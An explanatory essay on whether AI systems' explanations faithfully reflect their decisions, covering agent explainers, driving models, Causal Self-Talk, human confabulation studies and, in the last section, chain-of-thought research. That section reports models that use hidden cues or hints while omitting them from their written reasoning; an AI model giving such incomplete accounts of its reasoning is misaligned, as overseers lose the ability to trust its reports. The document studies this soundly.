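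The explanations also don't cover why the agent holds its beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* describes a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. On its way from one checkpoint to the next, it detects an obstacle and goes to a third checkpoint instead. All its sensor information and decisions pass through one central component, so its explainer can cite the obstacle as the reason for the change. But the design leaves tasks such as recognising objects to neural networks. If a network mistook a shadow for a barrel, the explainer could report that the rover believed there was an obstacle, but not why the network had made the mistake. The designers, who had not yet built the system, suggest showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle.

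Such explanations take a lot of preparation. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, describe a robot that works with people to move trolleys. It explains its next task using a graph of possible steps, and its designers adjusted the graph's settings by hand. The paper also compares nine ways for robots to store knowledge for explanations. Six support questions about the current plan, and only three support questions about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

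An accurate explanation doesn't necessarily reassure people. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who received the short, contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones. But neither group trusted them significantly more than people who received no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated.

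### Adding an explainer to a learned policy

A learned policy has no tree of plans to read, so some designers add a second network that learns to produce explanations. *Rationalization* did this for an agent that plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and collected 225 actions with matching remarks. They used these to write a grammar that generates similar sentences for any situation in the game, then trained the second network on those sentences.

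The explainer in a follow-up paper, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), receives the state of the game, the frog's position, its latest action and the number of lives left, none of which comes from inside the policy. Suppose one agent waits at the kerb because it has learned to avoid cars, while another waits because it has memorised a sequence of moves. If the explainer receives the same inputs for both agents, it will give the same reason for both.

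In the Frogger tests, 69% to 80% of the generated sentences, depending on the map, were of the type the grammar would produce for that situation. Always choosing the most common type would have been right at most 20% of the time. The network had therefore learned when a human player would make each kind of remark, but this score doesn't measure whether the remark was true of the agent.

The researchers also asked 53 people to watch three robots that behaved identically. One gave human-sounding reasons, another only announced its actions, and the third displayed utility values, the kind of number that many learned agents use to choose their moves. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, which one of them said "felt like a friend rather than a robot". The robot that displayed utility values was the least popular.

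An explainer can do better if it has access to the policy. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the driving network's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour after the fact. Their driving network divides the camera image into 240 regions and gives each one a weight. It then combines them into a single summary:

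y = Σ αᵢ × xᵢ, summed over all regions

Here xᵢ is the network's description of region i, and αᵢ is that region's weight. The weights add up to 1. The network uses the summary to set the car's acceleration and change of course, so a region with a weight near zero has almost no influence on either.

Kim and colleagues compared three explainers, all of which received the chosen acceleration and course. The "strongly aligned" explainer also received the driving network's weighted summaries. The "weakly aligned" one calculated its own weights, but training penalised it when they differed from the driving network's. The rationalising explainer could give weight to any part of the image. In one example, the driving network gave weight to a vehicle in front. The aligned explainers mentioned that the vehicle was moving slowly, while the rationalising explainer did not mention it and wrote that the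 car was turning right.

Human judges then rated the explanations for 250 stretches of video. They accepted 66.0% of the weakly aligned explanations, 64.0% of the rationalisations and 62.4% of the strongly aligned explanations, which came from the explainer with the most direct access to the driving network. These differences are too small to show that access to the network made the explanations more convincing.

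The ratings can't show which explanations were most faithful, because the judges could only decide whether a reason suited the video. The reasons in the training data had the same limitation, since they came from people who watched recordings of human drivers and imagined themselves as driving instructors, not from the drivers themselves. Kim and colleagues also point out that nobody can obtain a true human-written account of what the driving network was "thinking".

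Knowing which regions the network concentrated on is also only a partial explanation. It might give weight to a junction because there is a stop sign or because there could be one. Kim and colleagues add that some regions with high weights may have no effect on the car's behaviour, and suggest filtering these out in future work. When they made the network concentrate on fewer regions, so that its weights were easier to interpret, its average error in acceleration rose slightly, from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

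### One network for words and movements

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced Gato, a DeepMind system that performed 604 tasks with a single neural network. It could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Its designers converted all the training data into sequences of tokens, so the network could predict a button press or the turning force on a robot's joint the same way it predicted a word. The context determined which kind of token it produced. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), Gato had 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from existing data instead of by trial and error.

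*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a later system that extended this approach. It follows written instructions to handle objects, navigate, play video games and operate computer interfaces. In a simulated task of finding and picking up objects, it succeeded 83% of the time in unfamiliar surroundings.

Gato is the clearest early case of one network that both talks and acts, but that doesn't mean it can explain its actions. Its abilities to chat and to stack blocks could rely on largely separate patterns within the network. If so, what it said about the blocks would have little to do with what made the robot arm move.

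Some driving models try to create a closer connection by writing a reason before they plan a movement. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) processes information in this order:

camera images → recent motion → written reason → planned path

Each item can depend on everything before it. For example, if a lorry is blocking part of the lane, the model might write that it should move slightly right to get past, then plan a path for the next six seconds.

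Nvidia trained the model on 700,000 video clips with written reasons. People wrote some of the reasons, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote many of them. The human labellers had to identify possible causes from the two seconds before the driver's decision, so that they couldn't cite something that happened later. Nvidia then gave the model a reward of 1 if the steering and speed described in its reason matched its planned path, and 0 otherwise. Nvidia reports that this stage of training improved consistency by 37%.

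This reward checks what the car does but not why. If the model writes that it is slowing down for a pedestrian, it gets the reward as long as it slows down, even if it was responding to a red light. Nvidia also used a second AI model to grade the stated reasons, but this grader compared them with the labels in the training data. A label describes a sensible cause for the recorded driver's action, which may not be what caused the model's decision.

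Learning to write reasons seems to improve driving. Nvidia had versions of the model predict six paths each in difficult scenes and measured how far the best one was, on average, from the human driver's path. The error was 0.99 metres for a version that had learned only to plan paths and 0.87 metres for one that also wrote reasons. But this doesn't show that a given path depends on the reason written before it. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of Alpamayo that plans the path has access to the processed images and recent motion as well as the written reason, so it could plan a path from the images without using the reason.

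### Do the words match the movements?

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the written reasons of four driving models. For example, they changed a sentence about moving left around a lorry into one about moving right, while leaving the camera images alone. A network may react slightly to any change of wording, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

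effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

The table shows results for three of the models on the same real driving events. The distances are averages over the whole path. Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras for comparison. The last column covers scenes in which the unedited reason mentioned going left or right.

| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the reason | Change with cameras blanked | Path went in the stated direction |
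|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | less than 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's words usually matched its movements but had little influence on them. Deleting the reason changed the path more than rewriting the decision did. The most likely explanation is that the same images produced both the words and the path. A passenger would find AutoVLA's statements reliable about which way it was going, but that would be poor evidence that it was acting on its stated reasons.

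The results for Alpamayo-1.5 are almost the reverse. Rewriting its decision had a larger effect, but its own statements about left and right were no more reliable than chance. Deleting the reason had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. This suggests the model can usually plan much the same path without the sentence, though a misleading sentence can change the path.

Some of the Alpamayo models' mismatches on the direction test may not be real contradictions. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right of the line the car was initially heading along. A car that moves slightly right to pass a lorry on a road that bends left would therefore be judged to have gone left. Many of Alpamayo's statements concern small movements of this kind.

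Manalu and colleagues conclude that the connection between words and actions is weak, partly because changing a reason's meaning had at most about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a driver who can't see has lost almost all the information needed to drive. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path about two metres further than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of many traffic lanes.

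Extra training can apparently make a model's words affect its actions more. The tested version of Alpamayo-R1 had learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. When the researchers inserted a decision from another scene, the effect was 0.07 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.48 metres for Alpamayo-1.5. But the extra training didn't improve the match between stated and actual direction.

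Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. The models stopped mentioning the object, so their explanations depended on the images. But their planned paths didn't always match the new explanations. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move right because of a stopped lorry. With the lorry removed, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but it planned almost the same path as before.

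A model can also drive well without understanding what matters in a scene. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions about the causes of a car's behaviour in recorded scenes. For instance, a car may be crossing a junction because the light is green. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter only if they stepped into the road, and a parked car is irrelevant. The models' accuracy on these questions barely correlated with their accuracy in planning paths (r = −0.1). The best path planner came seventh on the questions.

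Training a model to drive may make it worse at such questions. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, compared with 71% for the general-purpose model with the same language component. Guessing would have scored about 46%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored lower perhaps partly because Chembu and colleagues counted answers in the wrong format as errors. The questions were also about recorded drives, not the models' own decisions.

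Chembu and colleagues directly tested whether Alpamayo-1.5's reasons influence its path, but only in one scene. When they substituted contradictory reasons, the path didn't change. Manalu and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 349 driving events, that provides better evidence that the words have some influence.

### Causal Self-Talk

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, tried to make an agent's statements about itself affect its behaviour. They begin with five requirements for a good method of explanation:

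- **Grounded:** the explanations use terms that people understand.
- **Flexible:** the method can produce different forms of explanation, such as sentences or graphs, for different kinds of system.
- **Minimally interfering:** it has little effect on how well the system learns and performs.
- **Scalable:** engineers can apply it to a network of any size.
- **Faithful:** the explanations accurately describe the system, and people can check this by changing an explanation and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

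A common method meets the first four. Engineers train a small extra network, called a decoder, to translate the agent's memory into words. But a decoder reveals only what the memory contains, and an agent may have stored the colour of a wall without ever using it to decide where to go.

One obvious remedy is to feed the decoder's message back into the agent. At each step, the agent then updates its memory as follows:

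new memory = f(new observation, last message, old memory)

This achieves very little. The message came from the agent's memory, so it adds no information and the agent can ignore it.

Roy and colleagues solved this problem by occasionally taking the memory away. They trained the agent in these steps:

1. The agent combines what it sees and any instructions with its last message and its memory, then chooses a movement.
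2. The decoder produces a new message from the updated memory. Training corrects the message by comparing it with the true state of the simulated world.
3. At some moments, the training program replaces the agent's memory with its memory from the start of the episode, but leaves the latest message in place.
4. Training adjusts the agent so that it can continue successfully with the help of that message.

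The researchers tried three definitions of success for the last step. In the first, the agent had to earn as much reward as possible after losing its memory. In the second, it had to reconstruct the memory it would otherwise have had. In the third, it had to choose the actions it would have chosen with its memory intact. The first definition requires the agent to act in the simulated world after the replacement, while the other two can use recordings of earlier episodes.

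They tested the method in a simulated 3D building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with a made-up name, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The ducks look identical, so the agent has to go into a room and face the duck to learn its name. The agent receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" and gets a reward if it walks into the right duck. It then returns to the central room for a new instruction. Between instructions, there is a 10% chance that the names get shuffled. To do well, the agent must remember which duck is where and notice when the names have been shuffled.

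Roy and colleagues first checked whether the agent went to the room where its message placed the duck it needed. Agents with Causal Self-Talk did about as well on this test as agents with ordinary decoders. The researchers then inserted a message that placed the duck in a randomly chosen room. This is like moving the marker on Ismael's map to see whether the ship changes course. Agents with ordinary decoders didn't respond, and feeding the message back made only a tiny difference. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk made the agent far more likely to go to the room in the inserted message.

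These messages had a fixed format that gave the location of every duck. Results were weaker when the agent used sentences that located one duck at a time, for example, that the gavagai was in the red room. The version that used rewards still worked best, and the version that copied the agent's usual actions had a moderate effect. The version that reconstructed memory either disrupted learning or didn't make the messages influential. In another test, the researchers shuffled the names before every instruction and inserted the new locations, and the agent could use this information to find ducks.

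In the test with inserted messages, the researchers had to reset the agent's memory to its starting state for the message to take effect. The experiment shows only that an agent without its recent memories follows the message. In normal operation, the agent has both its memory and the message, and it could rely mainly on its memory. Roy and colleagues suggest restoring more recent memories during training, so that the agent learns to combine a message with what it remembers.

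Resetting the memory to the start also means the message must contain everything relevant to the agent's next actions. Four locations are enough for the duck task, but Roy and colleagues accept that this would be unrealistic in a more complex environment. They also warn that the version with rewards may have worked well because an accurate message was the most useful for finding ducks. In other tasks, a false or obscure message might lead to a higher reward.

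The messages describe only the agent's beliefs about the building. Roy and colleagues think a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also cover goals and plans, and that their method could extend to these with suitable training data. Such data would be hard to get, because a simulator records where every duck is but not what preferences an agent has learned. To train the self-driving taxi to report that it favours roads that were common in its training, somebody would first have to discover that this was why it chose the river road.

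### Accuracy and generality

| Design | What passes between deciding and explaining | Is an accurate account possible? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent | The goals, beliefs and plans behind the action | Yes, and the design can guarantee it down to the level of beliefs | Programmers have to supply readable plans |
| Frogger explainer | The game situation and the action | Only by coincidence | People must be able to talk through the task |
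| Aligned driving explainer | The car's commands and the regions that the driving network weighted | Yes, but without a guarantee | The driving network needs readable weights and may drive slightly worse |
| Single network, such as Alpamayo | The written reason, along with the processed images and recent motion | Yes, but without a guarantee | Very little generality, but the words may have little influence |
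| Causal Self-Talk | A message from the agent's memory, which becomes part of its next input | Yes, for the beliefs covered by its training | Someone has to supply correct messages for training |

Only the BDI design can guarantee an accurate account, and only if the agent chooses its actions using the same goals, beliefs and values that the explainer reads. This is easiest to guarantee where programmers can foresee the situations the agent will face. The waste-store rover's designers think their approach could also work for agents that learn new plans, provided the explainer can read those plans. A network like Gato can learn hundreds of tasks because nobody has to write plans for it, but this also leaves an explainer with no plans to read.

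Causal Self-Talk is a promising compromise because it lets an agent learn its own policy while making some of its statements affect what it does. However, its success in a five-room building is weak evidence that it would work for a general agent. An agent that could cook dinner, repair a pipe and book a flight would need messages about far more than the locations of four objects, and its designers would need correct examples of those messages to train it.

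Engineers can also combine designs, as the rover's designers propose. If the taxi used explicit plans to choose its route and a neural network to handle its cameras and steering, it could truthfully explain why it took the river road, but not why it had mistaken a shadow for a child.

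## Why can a convincing explanation be wrong about the decision it explains?

People judge an explanation by whether it fits what they can see and already believe, but the real cause of a decision may be hidden or something they would never think of. Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the supposed cause, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the decision and the stated reason change together.

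### Changing one factor at a time

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes programs that explain an opaque AI system's decisions by repeatedly varying one feature of the input while holding the others constant. The same procedure can check an explanation from any source, with four possible results for each factor.

| | The explanation cites the factor | The explanation leaves it out |
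|---|---|---|
| Changing the factor changes the decision | Faithful on this point | Misses a real cause |
| Changing the factor makes no difference | Cites a false cause | Faithful on this point |

In an invented example, a household robot's charger is in a closet. Engineers run the robot 200 times, half with a low battery and half with a full one, and switch the room light on for half of each group. They count how often the robot goes to the closet.

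| | Light on | Light off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90 of 100 |
| Full battery | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20 of 100 |
| Total | 55 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 110 of 200 |

A factor's effect is the difference it makes to the proportion of runs that end in the closet:

effect of a low battery = 90/100 − 20/100 = 0.70

effect of the light = 55/100 − 55/100 = 0

After each trip, the robot's explanation module generates a reason for going. For 88 of the 110 trips (80%), the reason is about the light, either that the room was bright or that it was dark. The light has no effect on where the robot goes, though flipping the switch changes the explanation.

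The engineers could not fix this by making the module say "because the battery was low" every time. The robot made 20 of its trips, or 18%, with a full battery, so that explanation would be false for those trips. Something else caused them, perhaps a request for a broom.

A low battery didn't necessarily make the difference in all of the other 90 trips either. With full batteries, about 20 of those 100 runs would have ended in the closet anyway. If all 20 are among the 90 trips, the low battery made the difference in 70 of them. It can't have made the difference in more than 80, because only 80 of the runs would have ended elsewhere with a full battery. The engineers can't tell from the totals which trips depended on the low battery. To check a particular trip, they would have to restart the robot from the same state with a full battery. A faithful module has to explain each trip correctly,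 citing the battery for some and the broom for others.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the battery is low and someone has asked for a broom, and either would be enough to send the robot to the closet. If the engineers only charge the battery or only cancel the request, the robot still goes there. They would find the causes only by changing both at once.

### What people say about their own choices

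Psychologists have used much the same test on people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a set of experiments in which they changed something about a situation, measured how the change affected people's behaviour, and asked the people what had influenced them.

In a study presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by chose which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

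People also cited things that had no effect, as the robot did with the light. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The students found the scene equally moving with or without the description, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

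Another of their studies suggests where such reasons come from. Women read a job application and rated the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. A separate group never saw the application and guessed how such facts would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

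| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence but were very inaccurate about their other judgments, and in every case their reports roughly matched the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own judgments mostly apply common beliefs about what influences what. Most people know that good grades make a person seem intelligent, so the readers got that right. On this view, an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

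*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that cues about what the researchers expected could account for their results. It also objects to the comparison with observers. That comparison does have a weakness, because someone who remembers why an applicant seemed intelligent will give the same answer as a sensible guesser. Other critics reanalysed the job-application data with different statistics and concluded that the readers did have some access to their reasons.

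Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Nisbett and Wilson thought people would often be right in daily life, especially when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and few other causes seem plausible. For example, someone who has just been punched by a stranger knows why they dislike the stranger. The experiments therefore show that people can sincerely give false reasons for ordinary choices, but not how often they do so outside the laboratory.

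They also leave some doubt about individual decisions. A shopper who picked the stockings on the right might have chosen the same pair in any position, just as the robot would have made some of its low-battery trips with a full battery.

### Reasons for choices people didn't make

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients largely avoids this problem, because the researchers knew what had prompted each response. To treat these patients' severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand.

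*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known test. Researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it came up with a reason that fitted what it had seen. Gazzaniga calls this process "the Interpreter" and told BrainFacts, in *Splitting the Human Brain In Two*, that it works constantly in everyone to combine their actions into one story.

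Later research suggests that the two halves are less isolated than they seemed. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reports that these patients can say whether and where something has appeared anywhere in their field of vision. When early patients said they had seen nothing, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw. Tiny movements of the eyes or face may also carry information between the halves. The speaking half may therefore have had more information than the classic account assumes, but the patient still cited the chicken shed instead of the snow. A bigger limitation is that researchers have studied only a small group of such patients, who differ from one another, and people with intact brains might make fewer mistakes of this kind.

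Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, used a card trick to study individual choices by people with intact brains. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the rounds, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

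People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 rounds (13%), and in no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice "choice blindness". People's reasons for "choosing" the wrong face were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so these reasons can't have been memories of why they made their choice. Others praised something about the face they had originally picked, such as a smile, although the woman in front of them looked solemn.

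Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that many people notice such switches but don't mention them. In a computer test, first with colour photographs, they switched the picture in 8 of 30 rounds. The 41 participants reported 56% of the switches, and afterwards identified 83% of the ones they had not reported. Their pupils had widened at those pictures, as pupils do when people are surprised. Ten participants never reported a switch, and nine of them said they thought the switches were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen.

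These eight people knew which picture they had chosen and played along, so they were not confabulating, which means giving a false account of one's reasons while believing it. The challenge is weaker for faces. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white portraits, participants later picked out only 29% of the switches they had let pass, although their pupils had widened at those too. It is also easier to doubt a computer that shows the wrong picture for five seconds than a card that someone hands over. Choice blindness is probably real but less common than the 2005 figures suggest. A listener would have found it hard to tell who was confabulating and who was playing along.

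### How machines come to give false reasons

A machine's explanation can go wrong for some of the same reasons. The part that produces the explanation, like the patient's left hemisphere or the Frogger explainer, may have no access to the part that decides. If the robot's explanation module receives camera images but no battery reading, it can only guess that the battery was low.

Guesses tend to follow the reasons people usually give. Nisbett and Wilson thought their participants relied on explanations from their culture, and a language model learns the same explanations from its training text. If a model chose a pair of stockings because it came last in a list, it might still cite the soft fabric when asked why, because its training text would mention soft fabric far more often than list order. Better access to its own decision process might not help by itself, because learning to write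 what people say doesn't particularly train a model to check its explanations against that process.

Training can make this worse by rewarding explanations that listeners approve of, as it could with the bank's loan program. If people rated the robot's explanations from videos that showed the light but not the battery's charge, training could have taught the module to cite the light. Listeners are also fairly easy to please. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) cites psychological research in which adding information to a request made it more persuasive, even when the information was irrelevant.

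Finally, an explanation short enough to understand has to leave things out. Peters quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a completely faithful explanation of a model would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. A popular program called LIME produces only an approximate explanation. It makes small changes to an input, checks how the opaque system responds, and fits a much simpler formula that gives similar answers for similar inputs. For a system that diagnoses illnesses, the explanation might be "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu", even though the system itself doesn't use that formula.

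Leaving out minor causes is usually harmless, and "the battery was low" is a good explanation for most of the robot's trips. But a simple explanation can mislead when it replaces the real cause with something correlated with it. In Peters's example, an opaque program predicts who will reoffend after prison, using ethnicity as one of its main factors. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, so an explainer reports that the program relies on age. This explanation predicts many of the program's decisions correctly and sounds much more acceptable than one that cites ethnicity. Someone would have to compare people of the same age but different ethnicities to discover that it is false.

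### Sarkar's case against self-explanation

Sarkar argues that what a language model writes about its own answers is not an explanation at all:

1. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text.
2. A real explanation would draw on what produced the answer, such as the training data, the network's parameters or its activations (the numbers it calculates as it processes text).
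3. The model can't consult any of this when it writes the explanation.
4. The explanation therefore can't reflect how the model produced the answer, accurately or otherwise.

He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. He thinks asking for the answer and the reason in a single request doesn't help, since the reason is still only predicted text.

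The third step is too strong. When a typical language model writes a new token, it uses activations it calculated for the earlier text, including many of those that led to its answer. If the software has discarded them, the model recalculates them from the conversation. The model can't look up which training documents shaped its answer, but it has access to some information about how it reached that answer. We can't tell from the network's design whether the model uses that information in its explanation or just writes what a person would say.

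The second step sets a standard that most good explanations fail. "The battery was low" can be the right explanation for a trip to the closet without mentioning any numbers inside the network. Sarkar accepts that people rarely mention their neurons when they explain themselves and that their explanations are usually adequate. Suppose a chatbot answers in French and says it did so because the question was in French. If the user repeats the question in English and the chatbot answers in English, the explanation passes the intervention test.

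Sarkar could reply that anyone could have guessed that reason, and he accepts that exoplanations may be correct. His argument is more convincing as a claim that a model's account of itself deserves no more trust than an outsider's unless it proves more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson proposed this standard for people, and researchers have since applied it to language models by comparing the models' reports after acting with outsiders' predictions.

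The evidence Sarkar cites supports this weaker conclusion. Several studies had found that models often misstate the reasons for their answers, although another found that their explanations performed about as well as LIME's. These failures don't show that a model can't explain its answers correctly. Sarkar also describes the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. This shows the danger of asking a model to check its own output, but the lawyers were asking about a fact rather than the reason for a decision.

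Sarkar wants chatbots to say they cannot explain their own behaviour when a user asks for an explanation, and then to give arguments for and against the answer. The arguments would be useful because a user can check them without knowing how the model works. But the disclaimer would be false whenever the model could have named the right cause. A warning that the model's explanation may be wrong would be more accurate.

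### Should machines have to do better than people?

Some philosophers think critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. According to Peters, John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, yet society trusts doctors, judges and employers who explain themselves this way. They therefore consider it unfair to demand a complete and accurate causal account from a machine. Zerilli proposes that a machine's explanations should help people predict its decisions at least as well as human explanations do. Cameron Buckner makes a similar case and cites the choice-blindness experiments.

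The argument does show that it's unreasonable to expect an explanation to list every cause of a decision, since nobody can do that. But it also depends on people being about as unreliable as machines, and the evidence about people doesn't establish that. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations that would fool people. Many of the people who seemed blind to their choices may have been playing along. Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

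Peters's main reply is that people tend to live up to the reasons they give. In follow-up experiments, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen later preferred it when they saw the same pair again. In another study, researchers misled people about their answer to a political question, and the resulting change of opinion could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it. An employer who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with even less, so she has a motive to judge later applicants by experience. By contrast, if the explainer in the reoffending example cites age, the program still goes on using ethnicity.

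This is an advantage for anyone who deals with the employer later. But if she rejected the first applicant because of his accent, her explanation to him is still false, just as the taxi's was when it changed its route to match its story. Her later consistency could hide the truth, because her record would increasingly support the false reason. The contrast with machines also depends on their design. Peters has in mind separate explainers that can't affect the system they describe. A language model takes its earlier output as input, so a reason it gives early in a conversation can influence its later choices. Such a model might also live up to its stated reasons, and its consistency could likewise hide a false explanation.

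Peters also discusses a reply by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that institutions make up for individual weaknesses. A judge may not know why a defendant seems untrustworthy, but the judge has to follow legal rules and an appeal court can check the ruling. Peters adds that an expert's hunches often come from years of training in which other people checked the reasoning, although this training can also pass on prejudices. People could appeal machines' decisions too, but an appeal that examined only the stated reasons would miss the reoffending program's use of ethnicity, because age sounds like a respectable reason.

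A stronger answer is that machines are easier to test. An engineer can often rerun a program thousands of times with little effort, changing only the applicant's accent, but nobody can return an employer to the moment before she read an application and do the same. It is reasonable to demand more evidence where evidence is easier to get. The stakes are also higher when one program makes the same kind of decision about a million people, because a single hidden cause can affect all of them.

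The comparison with people can also support stricter standards for both people and AI systems. Investigators who suspect an employer of discrimination can apply the intervention test by sending pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting the replies, so they don't have to rely on what the employer says.

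## Does the reasoning a model writes before acting show why it acts?

A language model that reasons in writing before it acts leaves a record, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. There is no such record of what an employer was thinking just before she rejected an applicant.

A reasoning trace can cause a model's action because the model reads its own text as it continues, whereas an explanation given afterwards can't have caused it. For the traveller with a four o'clock meeting, the model might write that the 14:10 train takes 80 minutes and the walk from the station takes 15, work out an arrival time of 15:45 and answer yes. If someone changed "80" to "110" before the model continued, it would get 16:15 and answer no if it relied on its trace.

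But the trace need not be the whole cause of the answer, because the model also reads the traveller's question each time it writes a token. If the traveller mentioned hoping to catch that train, this might make the model more likely to say yes, regardless of the calculation's result. It might also lead the model to choose a short estimate for the walk. The calculation in the trace would then be correct, but the trace would leave out why the model used that estimate.

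Many researchers have nonetheless treated traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 presented the technique as a way to make a model interpretable. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to multiple-choice prompts. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the worked examples at the start of the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and cues like this reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 tasks. The models' written reasoning contained arguments for the merits of the wrong option but no mention of the pattern.

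According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people have used this research, the experiment rules out the simplest explanation, in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. The cue changed the answers although the traces never mentioned it, so it must have influenced them in some other way. This inference is only approximate, because the cue may have affected which arguments the model wrote down, and those arguments may then have led to the answer. In either case, someone who read the trace would not learn about the cue.

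The models Turpin tested reasoned in writing because the prompt asked them to. Later models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these models' written reasoning was more complete. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether it had mentioned the hint in its reasoning. In most settings, the models mentioned the hint in at least 1% of the cases where they had used it, but often in less than 20%.

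Results vary between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download and found faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes that training method predicted these scores better than model size did. Some of the variation between studies may come from how they measure faithfulness. Researchers usually have a program decide whether a trace acknowledges the hint, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that the score depends on which program they use.

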